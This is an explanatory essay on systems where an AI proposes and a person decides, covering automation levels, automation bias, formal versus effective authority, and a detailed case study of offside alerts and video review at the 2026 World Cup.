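# Designing and Testing Systems in Which an AI Proposes and a Person Decides

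## What it means for an AI to propose and a person to decide

An AI tool in a hospital highlights a suspect region on a patient's head CT scan and estimates the probability of bleeding inside the skull. A radiologist then looks at the images and decides on the diagnosis.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate a framework for human oversight of AI, and many other workplaces have similar arrangements. Banks run software that marks payments as possible fraud, and employees decide whether to block them. Recruiters receive shortlists, football referees receive offside alerts, and some companies have AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) that wait for an employee's approval before they send money or delete a file. The proposal is whatever the AI presents to the person, which may be an alert, a score, a recommended decision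 or a planned action. An alert is the simplest kind, since it only marks a case as needing attention. The reviewer is the person who receives the proposal and makes the final decision, whatever their job title. An override is a final decision that differs from the proposal.

### From detection to record

In the CT case, the work has six steps. In the first, detection, the software computes a number from the image, and the scan counts as suspicious if that number passes a cut-off somebody chose beforehand. The software then alerts or recommends. An alert might move the scan to the top of the radiologist's list, while a recommendation names a diagnosis. The radiologist then reviews the proposal by weighing it against any other evidence, such as the images, the patient's history or a phone call to the ward.

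Deciding comes next and is easy to confuse with reviewing, but a person can do one without the other. A radiologist who clicks "confirm" without opening the scan has decided without reviewing. A radiologist may also study the scan and conclude that the software is wrong, but be unable to decide because the system won't accept a different diagnosis.

After the decision, a person or a computer carries it out. For example, a surgeon operates, or a computer releases a payment that an employee has approved. Finally, the organisation records what happened. In the CT example, Gaube and colleagues include software that logs diagnoses for audit, a senior radiologist who audits them, and a safety officer who watches for drift, which is a change in the tool's performance over time. The radiologist and the safety officer look at many cases together, whereas the reviewer handles one patient at a time.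 Both need a record that keeps the proposal and the final decision as separate entries. If the hospital stores only the finished report, nobody can later count the overrides or find out which were right.

The six steps don't specify what happens to scans that trigger no alert. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, the software affects only the order in which the radiologist reads them and where they look first. If the hospital sends only the marked scans to a radiologist, the software makes the final decision on the rest. The hospital could then truthfully claim that a doctor decides on every alert, even though most patients' scans never reach a doctor.

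### How it differs from its neighbours

A quick way to tell this arrangement from similar ones is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Here, the proposal isn't carried out, so the payment isn't sent or the diagnosis isn't written. In other arrangements, doing nothing has a different result. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA report on cockpit design, described aircraft systems of each kind.

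Some machines decide alone. On the MD-11 airliner, computers detected certain subsystem failures and reconfigured the equipment without any action by the crew. Other machines act while a person watches and can stop them, an arrangement known in aviation as management by exception. A flight management computer, for example, follows its programmed route until the pilots enter a change, even if their attention drifts.

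In some systems, the person acts first and the machine corrects. The Airbus A320's computers limit the aircraft's bank angle, its pitch and the angle at which the wing meets the air, so a pilot who pulls too hard gets only as much as the limit allows. The MD-11 had softer limits, which pilots could override by applying extra force to the controls. Billings treated the choice between hard and soft limits as fundamental. In his view, hard limits put the designers in ultimate command, even though the pilot is still responsible for the flight.

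Writers on AI have labels for these arrangements, but the labels are imprecise. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, distinguish a human "in the loop", who corrects the system's outputs in real time, from a human "on the loop", who monitors a system that runs by itself, and a human "in command", who keeps ultimate authority over the system. Their example of "in the loop" is a researcher who checks an AI's selection of participants for a clinical trial, and their example of "in command" is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks in a trial. In both examples an AI proposes and a researcher decides, so a designer who has chosen one of these labels still does not know what to build. They also classify financial fraud detection as "on the loop", but a bank's software could either block payments and leave staff to release them, or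 flag payments and leave staff to block them.

That fraud example also shows a weakness in the do-nothing test. Suppose the software freezes a suspicious payment until an employee has looked at it. The employee makes the final decision on the payment, but for a customer waiting at a till, the software has already decided by freezing it.

### Where it sits on the scale of automation

In *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, a report for the American board that was planning the future of air traffic control, Fitts (1951) compared the strengths of people and machines to help decide which tasks to give to each. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general rules and exercising judgment. Machines were better at speed, force,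 tireless repetition, computation and doing many things at once. Fitts rightly warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. Finding a faint pattern in an image, a human strength in 1951, is now the CT software's half of the job. People still cite human judgment when they give the final decision to a person.

A list of strengths encourages designers to assign each task entirely to the person or the computer. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a finer division, a scale of levels of automation. They were studying underwater vehicles that an operator controls from a distance, through murky water and with delayed signals, where the operator and computer have to share a single task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scale in 2000 into the ten-level form that most people now use.

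| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | The person decides alone |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | The person decides, with no proposal |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The AI proposes and a person decides (a hiring shortlist) |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The AI proposes and a person decides (a suggested diagnosis) |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The AI proposes and a person decides (an agent's payment) |
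| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it in a set time | The machine acts and a person may stop it |
| 7–10 | Acts, and informs the person always (7), on request (8), at its own discretion (9) or not at all (10) | The machine decides alone |

The arrangement therefore covers levels 3 to 5. With the seemingly small step from level 5 to level 6, the system no longer waits for approval when the reviewer is busy or asleep, but goes ahead and acts.

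Aviation called level 5 "management by consent" well before the current wave of AI. Billings used the term for automation that pursues a goal by itself but needs the manager's consent before each new phase or critical procedure. In his example, an A320 crew could program the descent in advance, but the aircraft would not leave its cruising altitude until a pilot took an enabling action. He liked the principle because it kept pilots aware of what the automation was about to do and gave them a chance to object. He also expected it to matter more as "smart" decision aids arrived, because requiring consent is one way to monitor a system that people do not yet fully trust. But the consent had to be informed, and he wrote that designers did not yet know how to stop it "becoming perfunctory".

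The scale has no level for a machine that corrects a person's action, as the A320's limits do, or for a plain alert, which offers no option to approve. The 2000 revision dealt with alerts by splitting any task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The CT software, for example, automates much of the analysis but leaves the choice of treatment entirely to people. This approach allows automation and human control to increase together, which a single scale rules out. A better analysis of the scan may give the radiologist more control over the outcome.

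### The errors of the detector and the errors of the reviewer

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags a harmless case, and it misses when it fails to flag a harmful one. Each cell of the table below pairs the detector's result with the mistake a reviewer can make in response.

| | Haemorrhage present | No haemorrhage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | Hit. The reviewer errs by dismissing it. | False alarm. The reviewer errs by accepting it. |
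| Silence | Miss. The reviewer errs by failing to act. | Correct silence. The reviewer errs by treating the patient anyway. |

Three figures describe the detector. The hit rate is the share of real cases that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real cases. Reviewers get a sense of precision from the alerts they see all day, but they rarely learn the other two figures.

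Precision depends on how common the real cases are. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the proportion of cases that are real, then

precision = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, of which 200 show a haemorrhage, and a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector marks 180 of the 200 real cases and 490 of the 9,800 others. Its precision, the share of its 670 alerts that are real, is 27%. If only 20 of the 10,000 scans showed a haemorrhage, the same detector's precision would be about 3.5%. A vendor can therefore honestly quote a hit rate of 90% even when most of the alerts a radiologist sees are wrong.

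The reviewer repeats the detector's error by accepting a wrong proposal, or by doing nothing when the detector fails to make a proposal it should have made. For wrong proposals, the useful measure is the catch rate, the share of them that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer could reach a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything, so it is also necessary to count wrongful overrides, where the reviewer rejects a correct proposal.

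Errors are harder to guard against when the AI doesn't mark a scan. In the invented hospital, the 9,330 unmarked scans include 20 missed haemorrhages, about one in 470, so a radiologist who reads the unmarked scans carefully will nearly always find that the care was unnecessary.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal, or the absence of one, despite other evidence. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, gives the example of drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers. These drivers showed bias because they trusted the device over the river they could see ahead. Relying on the same device along an unfamiliar motorway is sensible, since it is usually right and the driver sees nothing to contradict it.

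When a system stays silent, the other evidence available to the person often depends on a check that they never make. Billings discussed two take-off accidents, a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas. In each, the crew apparently did not check that the aircraft was configured correctly for take-off, as their procedures required, and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission failed to sound. Airlines had introduced such warnings as a backup to the crew's own check, but Billings thought that after years of dependable service, crews had come to rely on them as the primary safeguard. He offered this as a possibility, based on accident and incident reports, from which one cannot tell what a crew was thinking. He also found the same shift in reports involving devices that warn pilots about altitude.

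### Formal and effective authority

Even an unbiased reviewer can fail if they have formal authority but not effective authority. Formal authority is the right, on paper, to make the final decision. A job description can grant it, and the law has its own tests for when a decision counts as human. Effective authority is the practical ability to reach a decision that differs from the proposal and carry it out.

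Suppose stock software draws up a shop's weekly order, and the manager who signs it is allowed to change any line. But the order arrives at 11:55 for a noon deadline, runs to 400 lines and shows no stock levels. The manager will sign it, with full formal authority over the order but almost no effective authority.

Gaube and colleagues set two conditions for intervening: a person must understand enough to recognise that something needs doing, and have the control to do it. The shop manager has too little information to meet the first condition and too little time to meet the second. The researchers warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. The Straits Times notes that Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.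 Such a rule gives senior engineers formal authority, but their effective authority depends on how many changes each must review in a day and on what happens to an engineer who keeps refusing them.

The gap between formal authority and the actual ability to decide also affects who takes the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the responsibility when a complex automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Someone with only formal authority can easily end up in this position, because the record shows that they approved the proposal but not that they lacked the time to check it.

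The shop manager and the driver who ended up in the river both went along with a bad proposal. But the driver could see the water and was able to steer, so a warning about trusting machines too much might have helped. That warning would not help the manager, who needs to receive the order at nine o'clock with the stock levels on it.

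## How football referees use offside alerts and video review

At the 2026 World Cup, football officials received proposals from two sources. A tracking system sent offside alerts to the assistant referees on the touchlines, and the video assistant referee (VAR), an official watching on screens in a separate room, told the referee when a decision looked wrong. In both cases, the officials on the pitch made the final decision. An offside alert reports a measurement, but the VAR often advises on judgements, such as whether a tackle was a foul, which leave the referee much more to decide.

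### How the 2026 offside system works

A player is in an offside position if, when a team-mate plays the ball, any part of the player's head, body or feet is in the opponents' half and closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. People tend to talk about "the last defender" because the goalkeeper is usually one of the last two opponents, but the rule counts any two. A player in an offside position commits an offence only by getting involved, for instance by playing the ball, challenging an opponent or blocking the goalkeeper's view.

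The system therefore needs everyone's position at the exact moment of the pass. FIFA, football's world governing body, installed 16 cameras in each stadium to track positions. Together they produce over 150 million data points per match, according to FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026). A sensor inside the ball helps time the pass by taking 500 readings a second, PBS reported. A forward sprinting at 8 metres a second covers 16 centimetres between two frames of video shot at 50 frames a second, but only 1.6 centimetres between two readings of the sensor. FIFA also added 3D scans of all 1,248 players to the system to make it more accurate and its replays easier to follow.

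The software finds the second-last opponent, draws a line level with the part of that player's body nearest the goal line (or level with the ball, if the ball is further forward), and measures how far each attacker is beyond the line. If an attacker is more than 10 centimetres beyond it, the assistant referee hears an alert, according to Hindustan Times' *No more endless delayed flags?*

The assistant then decides whether to raise the flag. According to a BBC Sport article, *No more delayed flag?*, assistants may keep the flag down if they suspect a malfunction. They may also have to wait because the alert concerns only the player's position. If a forward in an offside position leaves the ball for an onside team-mate, there may be no offence, so flagging as soon as the alert sounds could stop a legitimate attack.

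A player can be offside even when the assistant gets no alert. The system doesn't send one for offsides of 10 centimetres or less, and according to the BBC article it also has limitations when players are on the ground or several are too close together. In these cases assistants rely on their own view, and the VAR checks the position if the move leads to a goal or a penalty. Assistants who get used to the alert could treat its absence as proof that a player was onside, much as Billings suspected airline crews of relying on their take-off warnings.

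The VAR also checks the flags that assistants do raise. When Colombia's Davinson Sánchez headed the ball into Portugal's net in stoppage time, the assistant flagged at once, and the VAR confirmed that Sánchez was offside, apparently by part of a boot (Business Standard, *How five VAR interventions reshaped the World Cup knockout picture*).

FIFA wanted the alert mainly to reduce delayed flags. The *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* of the International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of the game, lets an assistant hold back the flag when a player is about to score or has a clear run towards the penalty area. This makes sense because officials can cancel a goal after a late flag but can't restore an attack they wrongly stopped. But the delay means players keep sprinting and tackling in a move that may not count. In May 2025, the Nottingham Forest striker Taiwo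 Awoniyi collided with a goalpost after an assistant had held back an offside flag, and doctors placed him in an induced coma.

People decide whether an offside player who never touches the ball has interfered with play. Johannes Holzmüller, FIFA's director of innovation, stressed that the system does not determine this. FIFA does provide software that rebuilds the match in 3D from the tracking data, so the VAR can check from the goalkeeper's position whether an attacker was in the way. But IFAB still classes interference as a subjective decision, for which the referee should normally watch the footage in person.

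### What changed after 2022

At the 2022 World Cup, the offside system sent its information to the VAR, who passed it on to the referee. It used 12 tracking cameras and a ball sensor that took 500 readings a second, according to a FIFA statement in the NZ Herald. The 2026 version still informs the VAR but also informs the assistant referees directly, according to the definition of the advanced system in IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026).

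Before the 2026 World Cup, FIFA used a direct alert with a threshold of 50 centimetres, but reports disagree about where. TNT Sports' *Updated semi-automated offside technology will be introduced at World Cup* (2026) places it at the 2022 World Cup, while the BBC article places it at the Intercontinental Cup and the Club World Cup. The BBC article is probably right, because FIFA says it trialled the advanced system at the 2024 Intercontinental Cup and then used it at the 2025 Club World Cup, with automatic alerts to match officials for "clear offsides". TNT's article also says that officials previously had to wait for the VAR to tell them about an offside, which is hard to reconcile with a direct alert in 2022.

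| Competition | Who received the information first | Distance that triggered a direct alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World Cup 2022 | The VAR | No direct alert |
| Intercontinental Cup 2024 and Club World Cup 2025 | Match officials for clear offsides, the VAR for difficult ones | More than 50 cm |
| World Cup 2026 | Assistant referees for clear offsides, the VAR for close ones | More than 10 cm |

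### Video review of judgement calls

When the VAR advises a referee about a foul, a person, not software, makes the proposal. The arrangement is otherwise the same. Unlike in most workplaces, the proposals and final decisions in football are public enough for researchers to count.

IFAB originally limited the VAR to four situations: goals, penalties, direct red cards and mistaken identity, where the referee punishes the wrong player. For the 2026/27 season it added red cards that result from a clearly wrong second yellow card, and extended mistaken identity to cases where the referee punishes the wrong team. It also let competitions add corner kicks, as long as the correction doesn't delay the restart. The World Cup adopted the wider list, as AP's *VAR's scope widens to include corners and second yellow cards* (2026) reported.

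The referee must first make a decision as if there were no VAR. IFAB forbids referees to leave a decision to the VAR, partly because that would cause serious problems if the technology failed. The VAR then checks the footage of every goal, penalty and red card, and usually says nothing if the decision looks acceptable.

If the VAR sees a probable "clear and obvious error" or "serious missed incident", they tell the referee and can recommend a review, but only the referee can start one. The referee normally watches the incident on a pitchside monitor for judgement calls, but usually relies on the VAR's description for facts such as a player's position. The referee then makes the final decision, with no time limit. If the referee does nothing, the original decision stands.

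Under the "clear and obvious" threshold, disagreeing with the referee isn't enough reason for the VAR to intervene. According to the *VAR* guide from England's Premier League, the referee tells the VAR what they saw, and the VAR can recommend a change if the footage doesn't match. So if a referee accurately describes the contact in a tackle and judges it fair, a VAR who would have given a foul should generally not intervene. The league doesn't apply this threshold to offside positions. Its *Video Assistant Referees* (2024) lists offside among the factual decisions that the VAR can correct however small the error.

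The VAR has more freedom to intervene when the referee missed an incident. At the 2026 World Cup, Egypt had a goal against Argentina disallowed for a foul at the other end of the pitch. Pierluigi Collina, FIFA's head of refereeing, defended the decision, saying the VAR can intervene over any foul the referee did not see, whether or not it "appears 'obvious'" (Dawn, *FIFA's embrace of technology backfires in controversy-riven World Cup*). On Collina's reading, the threshold protects a referee's judgement only if the referee saw and judged the incident.

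### How often referees follow the advice

Premier League referees nearly always change their decision after going to the monitor. Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026), in *Psychology at the screen*, went through Sky Sports reports on 1,520 matches from the 2021/22 to 2024/25 seasons. They found 250 referrals to the monitor, or about one every six matches. Referees changed 233 decisions and kept 12. In the other five cases, the referee hadn't seen the incident, so there was no original decision. Excluding those five, referees changed their decision 95% of the time.

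A referee who changes a decision is accepting the VAR's proposal, so the 12 decisions that referees kept count as overrides. The 95% acceptance rate could mean that VARs refer only clear mistakes or that referees defer to them, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

Walker and colleagues also found that the season, the score, the minute, the attendance and playing at home did not predict whether the referee would change a decision. They take this as a sign that officials are consistent. I am wary of this conclusion because 12 kept decisions are too few to reveal anything but a very large effect. Their statistical model classified 95.1% of cases correctly, but guessing "changed" every time would be just as accurate.

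The researchers give more weight to the finding that nine of the 12 kept decisions concerned the home team. About seven would be expected by chance, because 60% of all the reviewed decisions concerned the home team. The researchers suggest that home supporters sitting close to the monitor might influence the referee, and that the league could move the monitor into the tunnel, but they accept that the result may be a coincidence.

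We can't tell from any of this whether the final decisions were correct. For evidence on that, Walker and colleagues cite Spitz and colleagues (2021), who studied 2,195 matches in 13 countries during VAR's first seasons, 2016/17 and 2017/18. VARs made 9,732 checks, which led to 795 reviews. The share of correct decisions rose from 92.1% to 98.3%, which means wrong decisions fell from about one in 13 to one in 59.

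This is a large improvement, but it was measured only on decisions with an agreed answer. Spitz and colleagues excluded "grey zone" incidents, where the five to ten referees who assessed them did not all agree. The exclusion is reasonable because a decision can't be scored without a correct answer. But it removes many of the incidents that people argue about, where a human final decision seems most valuable. Video may also help referees with those incidents, but the accuracy figures don't cover them.

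Who gives the advice also seems to matter. Garretsen and colleagues (2025), whose work Walker and colleagues also summarise, examined VAR interventions in the top Dutch league between 2019 and 2021. Younger, less experienced and lower-ranked VARs recommended more interventions, and referees were more likely to dismiss their recommendations. Referees may find it easier to refuse a junior colleague. Junior VARs may also recommend reviews in weaker cases, so referees would reject more of their advice even if they judged only the footage. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show referees identical clips and recommendations while varying the VAR's stated rank.

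Folhapress' *VAR aparece mais nesta Copa* (2026) reports an unofficial count for the 2026 World Cup, which the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo based on data from Opta, a sports statistics company. In the group stage, referees changed 42 of the 44 decisions they reviewed, or 95%, compared with 92% at the same stage in 2022. But 21 of the 44 reviews concerned corner kicks, which the VAR corrects by speaking to the referee, without the referee going to the monitor. If all 21 ended in a correction, as the article implies, referees changed 21 of the other 23 decisions, or 91%.

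Corners also explain most of the apparent growth in video review. Dawn's article gives 20 interventions in the 64 matches of the 2018 World Cup and fewer than 30 in 2022. The 72 group matches of 2026 had 44, but without the corners that is about one review every three matches, roughly the same as in 2018. The comparison is approximate because the two counts may define an intervention differently.

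Some journalists and supporters also counted which teams benefited. Argentina and Mexico had the most calls in their favour, according to *What does VAR data show about 'favouritism' in Fifa World Cup 2026?* (Arroyo, 2026), but analysts cautioned that this did not prove bias. A team could benefit often because referees had made more mistakes against it.

### Iran v Egypt and the referee's authority

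On 26 June 2026, Iran and Egypt were drawing 1–1 in Seattle when Iran's Shoja Khalilzadeh scored in the 93rd minute. A win would have taken Iran into the World Cup's knockout round for the first time. But the officials disallowed the goal for offside after a video review, AP reported, and results in other matches later eliminated Iran. The referee was Szymon Marciniak, according to The Peninsula's *Iran have certain World Cup last-32 place snatched away* (2026).

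The decision confused people because an Egyptian defender, Yasser Ibrahim, was closer to the goal than Khalilzadeh. Fox Sports' *Why Iran's Late Goal Against Egypt Was Ruled Out For Offside* explains that the goalkeeper had come out and was further from the goal than Khalilzadeh. That made Ibrahim the last opponent and his team-mate Hamza Abdelkarim the second-last, and Khalilzadeh was closer to the goal than Abdelkarim.

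Business Standard instead reports that another Iranian player was offside earlier in the move and interfered with defenders. In that case, the officials would have had to make a judgement. In Fox's more detailed account, they only had to establish Khalilzadeh's position, because he played the ball himself.

The match is the main example in *Algorithmic Refereeing at the 2026 World Cup*, an article by Anisi, a law professor, on the international law blog Opinio Juris. The laws of football give the referee full authority and allow technology to assist. Anisi argues that helping a referee decide is different from making a decision that the referee then announces, and that the 2026 system has drifted towards the second.

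In Anisi's account, the alert goes straight to the referee's earpiece while a 3D image of the players appears on the stadium screens. The referee can still reject the alert, but only in front of tens of thousands of spectators and a worldwide television audience who have just seen the computed answer. Anisi concludes that referees keep their formal authority but lose much of their real authority, which the previous section called effective authority.

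Some of Anisi's details are wrong. FIFA and IFAB both say that the direct alert goes to the assistant referees, not the referee. He also describes the system as having "ten-centimeter precision", but 10 centimetres is the distance that triggers an alert, not the system's measurement accuracy. The officials disallowed Khalilzadeh's goal after a video review, so the case doesn't show a direct alert forcing a referee's decision.

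The pressure he describes could still exist, whoever hears the alert. The player scans also make the 3D replays on television clearer, and FIFA says that viewers can immediately tell which players are involved in an offside. If an official rejected a correct alert, broadcasters could show the public a replay that contradicted the decision.

Whether this pressure does harm depends on what the official gives up. Before the technology, assistants judged offside positions by eye, and a wrong flag was simply a mistake. If the computed position is correct, a referee who rejects it is wrong to do so, and nothing is lost if the crowd discourages that. Anisi cites a 2025 study of German football officials in which the perceived success of refereeing technology depended on preserving the referee's autonomy, not on accuracy. But that finding concerns how people feel about the technology, and referees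 could value their autonomy even where it only allows them to make wrong decisions.

The weakness in this reply is that officials can't always know that the measurement is correct. The NZ Herald reported in 2023 that FIFA had not given details of the margin of error for the system it used in 2022. Without that figure, nobody outside FIFA can be certain that a player who appears to be 3 centimetres offside is offside.

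The ball sensor poses the same difficulty. When Croatia played Portugal in the knockout round, Joško Gvardiol appeared to equalise for Croatia in the 13th minute of stoppage time. The sensor had registered a slight touch by his team-mate Igor Matanović, which put Gvardiol offside. PBS reported that the replays did not show the contact, and Dawn's article suggests that the ball may have brushed Matanović's hair. The officials had no independent evidence to check the reading against, so they could only accept it or reject it without a reason.

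An assistant referee's power to ignore an alert is more useful against large faults, such as an alert for a player standing two metres onside, because the assistant can see that something is wrong. When the system stops working, it also helps to have officials who are used to making decisions. On 13 June, a fault in the offside system left doubt over whether Switzerland's Remo Freuler had been offside before Qatar's goalkeeper brought him down. The officials confirmed the penalty and Switzerland scored from it, but broadcast replays seemed to show Freuler offside, according to FourFourTwo's *FIFA statement confirms cause of 'distrustful' VAR error in Switzerland vs Qatar*. FIFA released two images of the incident but not the pictures with player avatars, according to BBC News' *Was this offside?* (2026), and whether he was offside remained unresolved. The officials had to rely more on their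 own judgment, which gave supporters less reason to trust the decision.

Anisi's other objection concerns appeals. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which settles legal disputes in sport, generally won't review a referee's decision on the field of play without proof of bad faith, arbitrariness or a legal error. Anisi says this rule assumes that a person saw and judged the incident. If software in effect made the decision, the court has nobody whose good faith it can examine. He calls this a "responsibility gap".

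I doubt that the gap would have changed much for Iran. The record names a referee who took the decision, and under IFAB's protocol, neither a malfunction of the VAR technology nor a wrong decision involving the VAR invalidates a match, in principle. An appeal over a mistaken offside would therefore face much the same obstacle whether a person or a computer made the mistake. A repeated fault is a bigger worry. If the cameras in one stadium were slightly out of position, they could distort every close offside there, and the same rules would protect all the affected results.

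Anisi would accept the system if it met three conditions: the referee can really refuse an alert, an identifiable person answers for each decision, and outsiders can check the technology for systematic bias. For measured offsides, checking for bias would probably help most. A referee free to reject any alert would still never notice if the cameras placed players 4 centimetres too far forward, but an engineer could find the error in an afternoon by having people stand at known positions on the pitch.

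## Choosing which decisions a person should make

An organisation that installs a detector has to choose which cases a person will still decide. Five questions help, and it makes sense to ask them in this order:

1. Is the question one of measurement or of judgement?
2. Does the person know something that the AI doesn't?
3. Can the organisation undo a wrong decision?
4. How many decisions are there, and how fast do they come?
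5. What is the person there for?

The first four show whether a person is likely to improve the decisions. The fifth can justify having a person decide even if that person won't improve them.

### Measurement or judgement

On 1 July 2026, the American striker Folarin Balogun had two decisions go against him in a World Cup match with Bosnia and Herzegovina. In the first half he seemed to have scored, but the tracking system showed that he was slightly offside, and the goal didn't count. Half an hour later, his boot scraped down a defender's leg and onto the ankle. The video assistant referee flagged the contact, and the referee, Raphael Claus, watched it in slow motion and sent Balogun off.

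*What the Balogun red card can teach us about AI and judgment* (Netzer, Frank and Magnone, 2026) argues that organisations should automate measurable decisions and leave those that need judgement to experienced people. It compares a goal that nobody argued about with a red card that people argued about for days. The officials had plenty of data for both decisions, but the paper argues that the questions were of different kinds. Offside depends on whether a player has crossed a line, whereas people can agree about every frame of the video and still dispute whether a tackle was reckless or only unlucky. The paper concludes that a "ceremonial human role" in measurable decisions usually adds only delay and a chance of error. It adds that the decisions left to people will attract more scrutiny as the easy ones disappear.

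Fencing is a useful test of this argument because a single hit can raise both kinds of question. An electrical circuit detects when a weapon touches the opponent and lights a lamp. In épée, the lamps nearly decide the score. A fencer who lights a lamp scores, and both score if they hit within about a twenty-fifth of a second of each other. In foil and sabre, only one fencer can score, so if both lamps light, the referee decides who had the right of way, which roughly means who started the attack and kept it going.

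The International Fencing Federation's rules divide authority in the same way. Except as a penalty, the referee can't award a hit that the device did not register, but must annul some hits that it did register, such as one that a fencer began after the call to halt.

The distinction between measurement and judgement works in fencing, but only after someone has split the decision into parts. "Who scored?" involves both, while "did the blade touch?" is a measurement and "who had the right of way?" is a judgement. The split also depends on how the scoring device is set. In sabre, after one fencer hits, the device accepts a hit from the other for 170 milliseconds, a window the federation lengthened from 120 milliseconds in 2016. A longer window lets more double hits register, which leaves more for the referee to judge.

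People must also agree on what to measure. In baseball, a pitch that the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if it passes through the strike zone and a ball if it doesn't. *Inside Baseball* (2026) explains that the rulebook describes the zone as a three-dimensional prism above home plate, but the camera-based system that Major League Baseball (MLB) adopted in 2026 enforces a different one. The *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, defines this zone as 17 inches wide, with its bottom at 27% of the batter's height and its top at 53.5%, and the system checks the ball only as it passes the middle of the plate. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier versions followed the rulebook more closely, but players found the resulting calls unfamiliar. The league therefore adjusted the zone to fit the calls that players were used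 to.

Netzer and colleagues' business examples are less convincing than their football ones. In one, they would let software handle "a transaction that matches every marker of fraud" without a person. Whether a payment is fraudulent is a matter of fact, but nobody can measure it while the payment is waiting, so the software predicts it from the markers. An honest customer buying an expensive camera abroad at 3 a.m. may match them all. A suspected haemorrhage on a CT scan is also a prediction. Unlike a judgement, a prediction has a right answer that often comes to light later, so an organisation can count the errors. Much of the work that AI does in banks and hospitals is prediction, for which the next question matters most.

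### What the person knows

A reviewer can correct a prediction only with evidence or skill that the AI lacks. For example, a radiologist may have heard from the ward that the patient fell that morning. A bank employee who sees only the data the software used, and has no special skill in reading it, is unlikely to improve on its score. Before giving someone the final decision, a designer should be able to name the extra evidence and show that it arrives in time.

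The reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for that evidence. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied companies that gave managers hiring recommendations based on a job test but let them override these. The more often managers did so, the sooner their hires tended to leave. This suggests that many of the overrides reflected bias or error rather than knowledge the test had missed.

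The reviewer's viewpoint matters too. In baseball's 2026 season, the batter, pitcher or catcher could ask the automated system to check an umpire's call. Catchers succeeded in 59% of their challenges, batters in 49% and pitchers in 40%, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers crouch directly behind the plate. Pitchers are 50 to 55 feet away and often still moving when the ball arrives, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. The three groups challenge different pitches, so the percentages don't measure only how well each group sees the ball. But the results are still a reason to choose a reviewer who has a good view, even if that person isn't the most senior.

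### What the organisation can undo

If mistakes are easy to reverse, the software can act first and a person can deal with complaints. If they are hard to reverse, the person should decide before the software acts. One system may need both arrangements, because one of its two kinds of error is often easier to reverse than the other. A bank can release a wrongly blocked payment in a minute, but may never recover money sent to a thief. It could let the software block payments by itself and require an employee's approval to release suspicious ones.

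Correcting a decision doesn't always undo its effects. In tennis, a mistaken "out" call stops the rally. If a review shows that the ball was in, the umpire has to award the point or order a replay, because the players can't resume the rally. A mistaken "in" call during a rally is easier to correct, because the player who hit the ball out loses the point. Football has the same asymmetry, so assistant referees may delay an offside flag.

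### How many decisions, and how fast

Suppose a company's software makes 10,000 proposals a day and each takes two minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take 333 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 42 people. A company that assigns four people to the job has in effect chosen to give each proposal less than 12 seconds.

Reviewers may run short of attention even when they have enough time. Archsmith, Heyes, Neidell and Sampat compared more than 3 million calls made by 127 home-plate umpires between 2008 and 2018 with pitch-tracking data, according to the University of Maryland. They found that umpires tend to use up their attention over a game and give more of it to calls with higher stakes, as Maryland Today reported. If office work is similar, a hundred trivial approvals in the morning leave a reviewer with less attention for a serious case in the afternoon.

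When there are too many decisions, or no time for a person to make them, people can still set the rules beforehand and check a sample afterwards. They can also review only the cases that cross an alert threshold, or only those where the people affected ask for a review, as players can in tennis and baseball.

### What the person is there for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, Vanderbilt Law Review, 2023) lists several roles for a person besides correcting errors, the only role discussed so far. The person may be there to give reasons for a decision, answer for the result, respect the dignity of the person affected, stop the system in an emergency, or slow it down. Netzer and colleagues count friction as a drawback of human involvement, but it is the intended effect when the person's job is to slow the system down.

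The three legal scholars criticise laws that require a human in the loop without specifying the role, because each role needs something different. For example, a council might use software to propose whether to stop a family's housing benefit. An official who is there to correct errors needs the family's records and enough time to read them. An official who gives reasons must know why the family no longer qualifies, since "the system scored you at 0.82" isn't a reason the family can contest. An official who answers for the result needs the power to refuse the proposal. Without it, they become the moral crumple zone that Elish described. If the aim is to treat the family with respect, somebody should probably listen to them before deciding, because an official who approves the letter without speaking to them does little for their dignity, even if the decision is accurate.

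These roles can also conflict. An official who listens to a family's moving story may give them a better hearing but a less accurate decision. An organisation may reasonably accept that, but it should first estimate how many extra errors will result.

### The break-even rule

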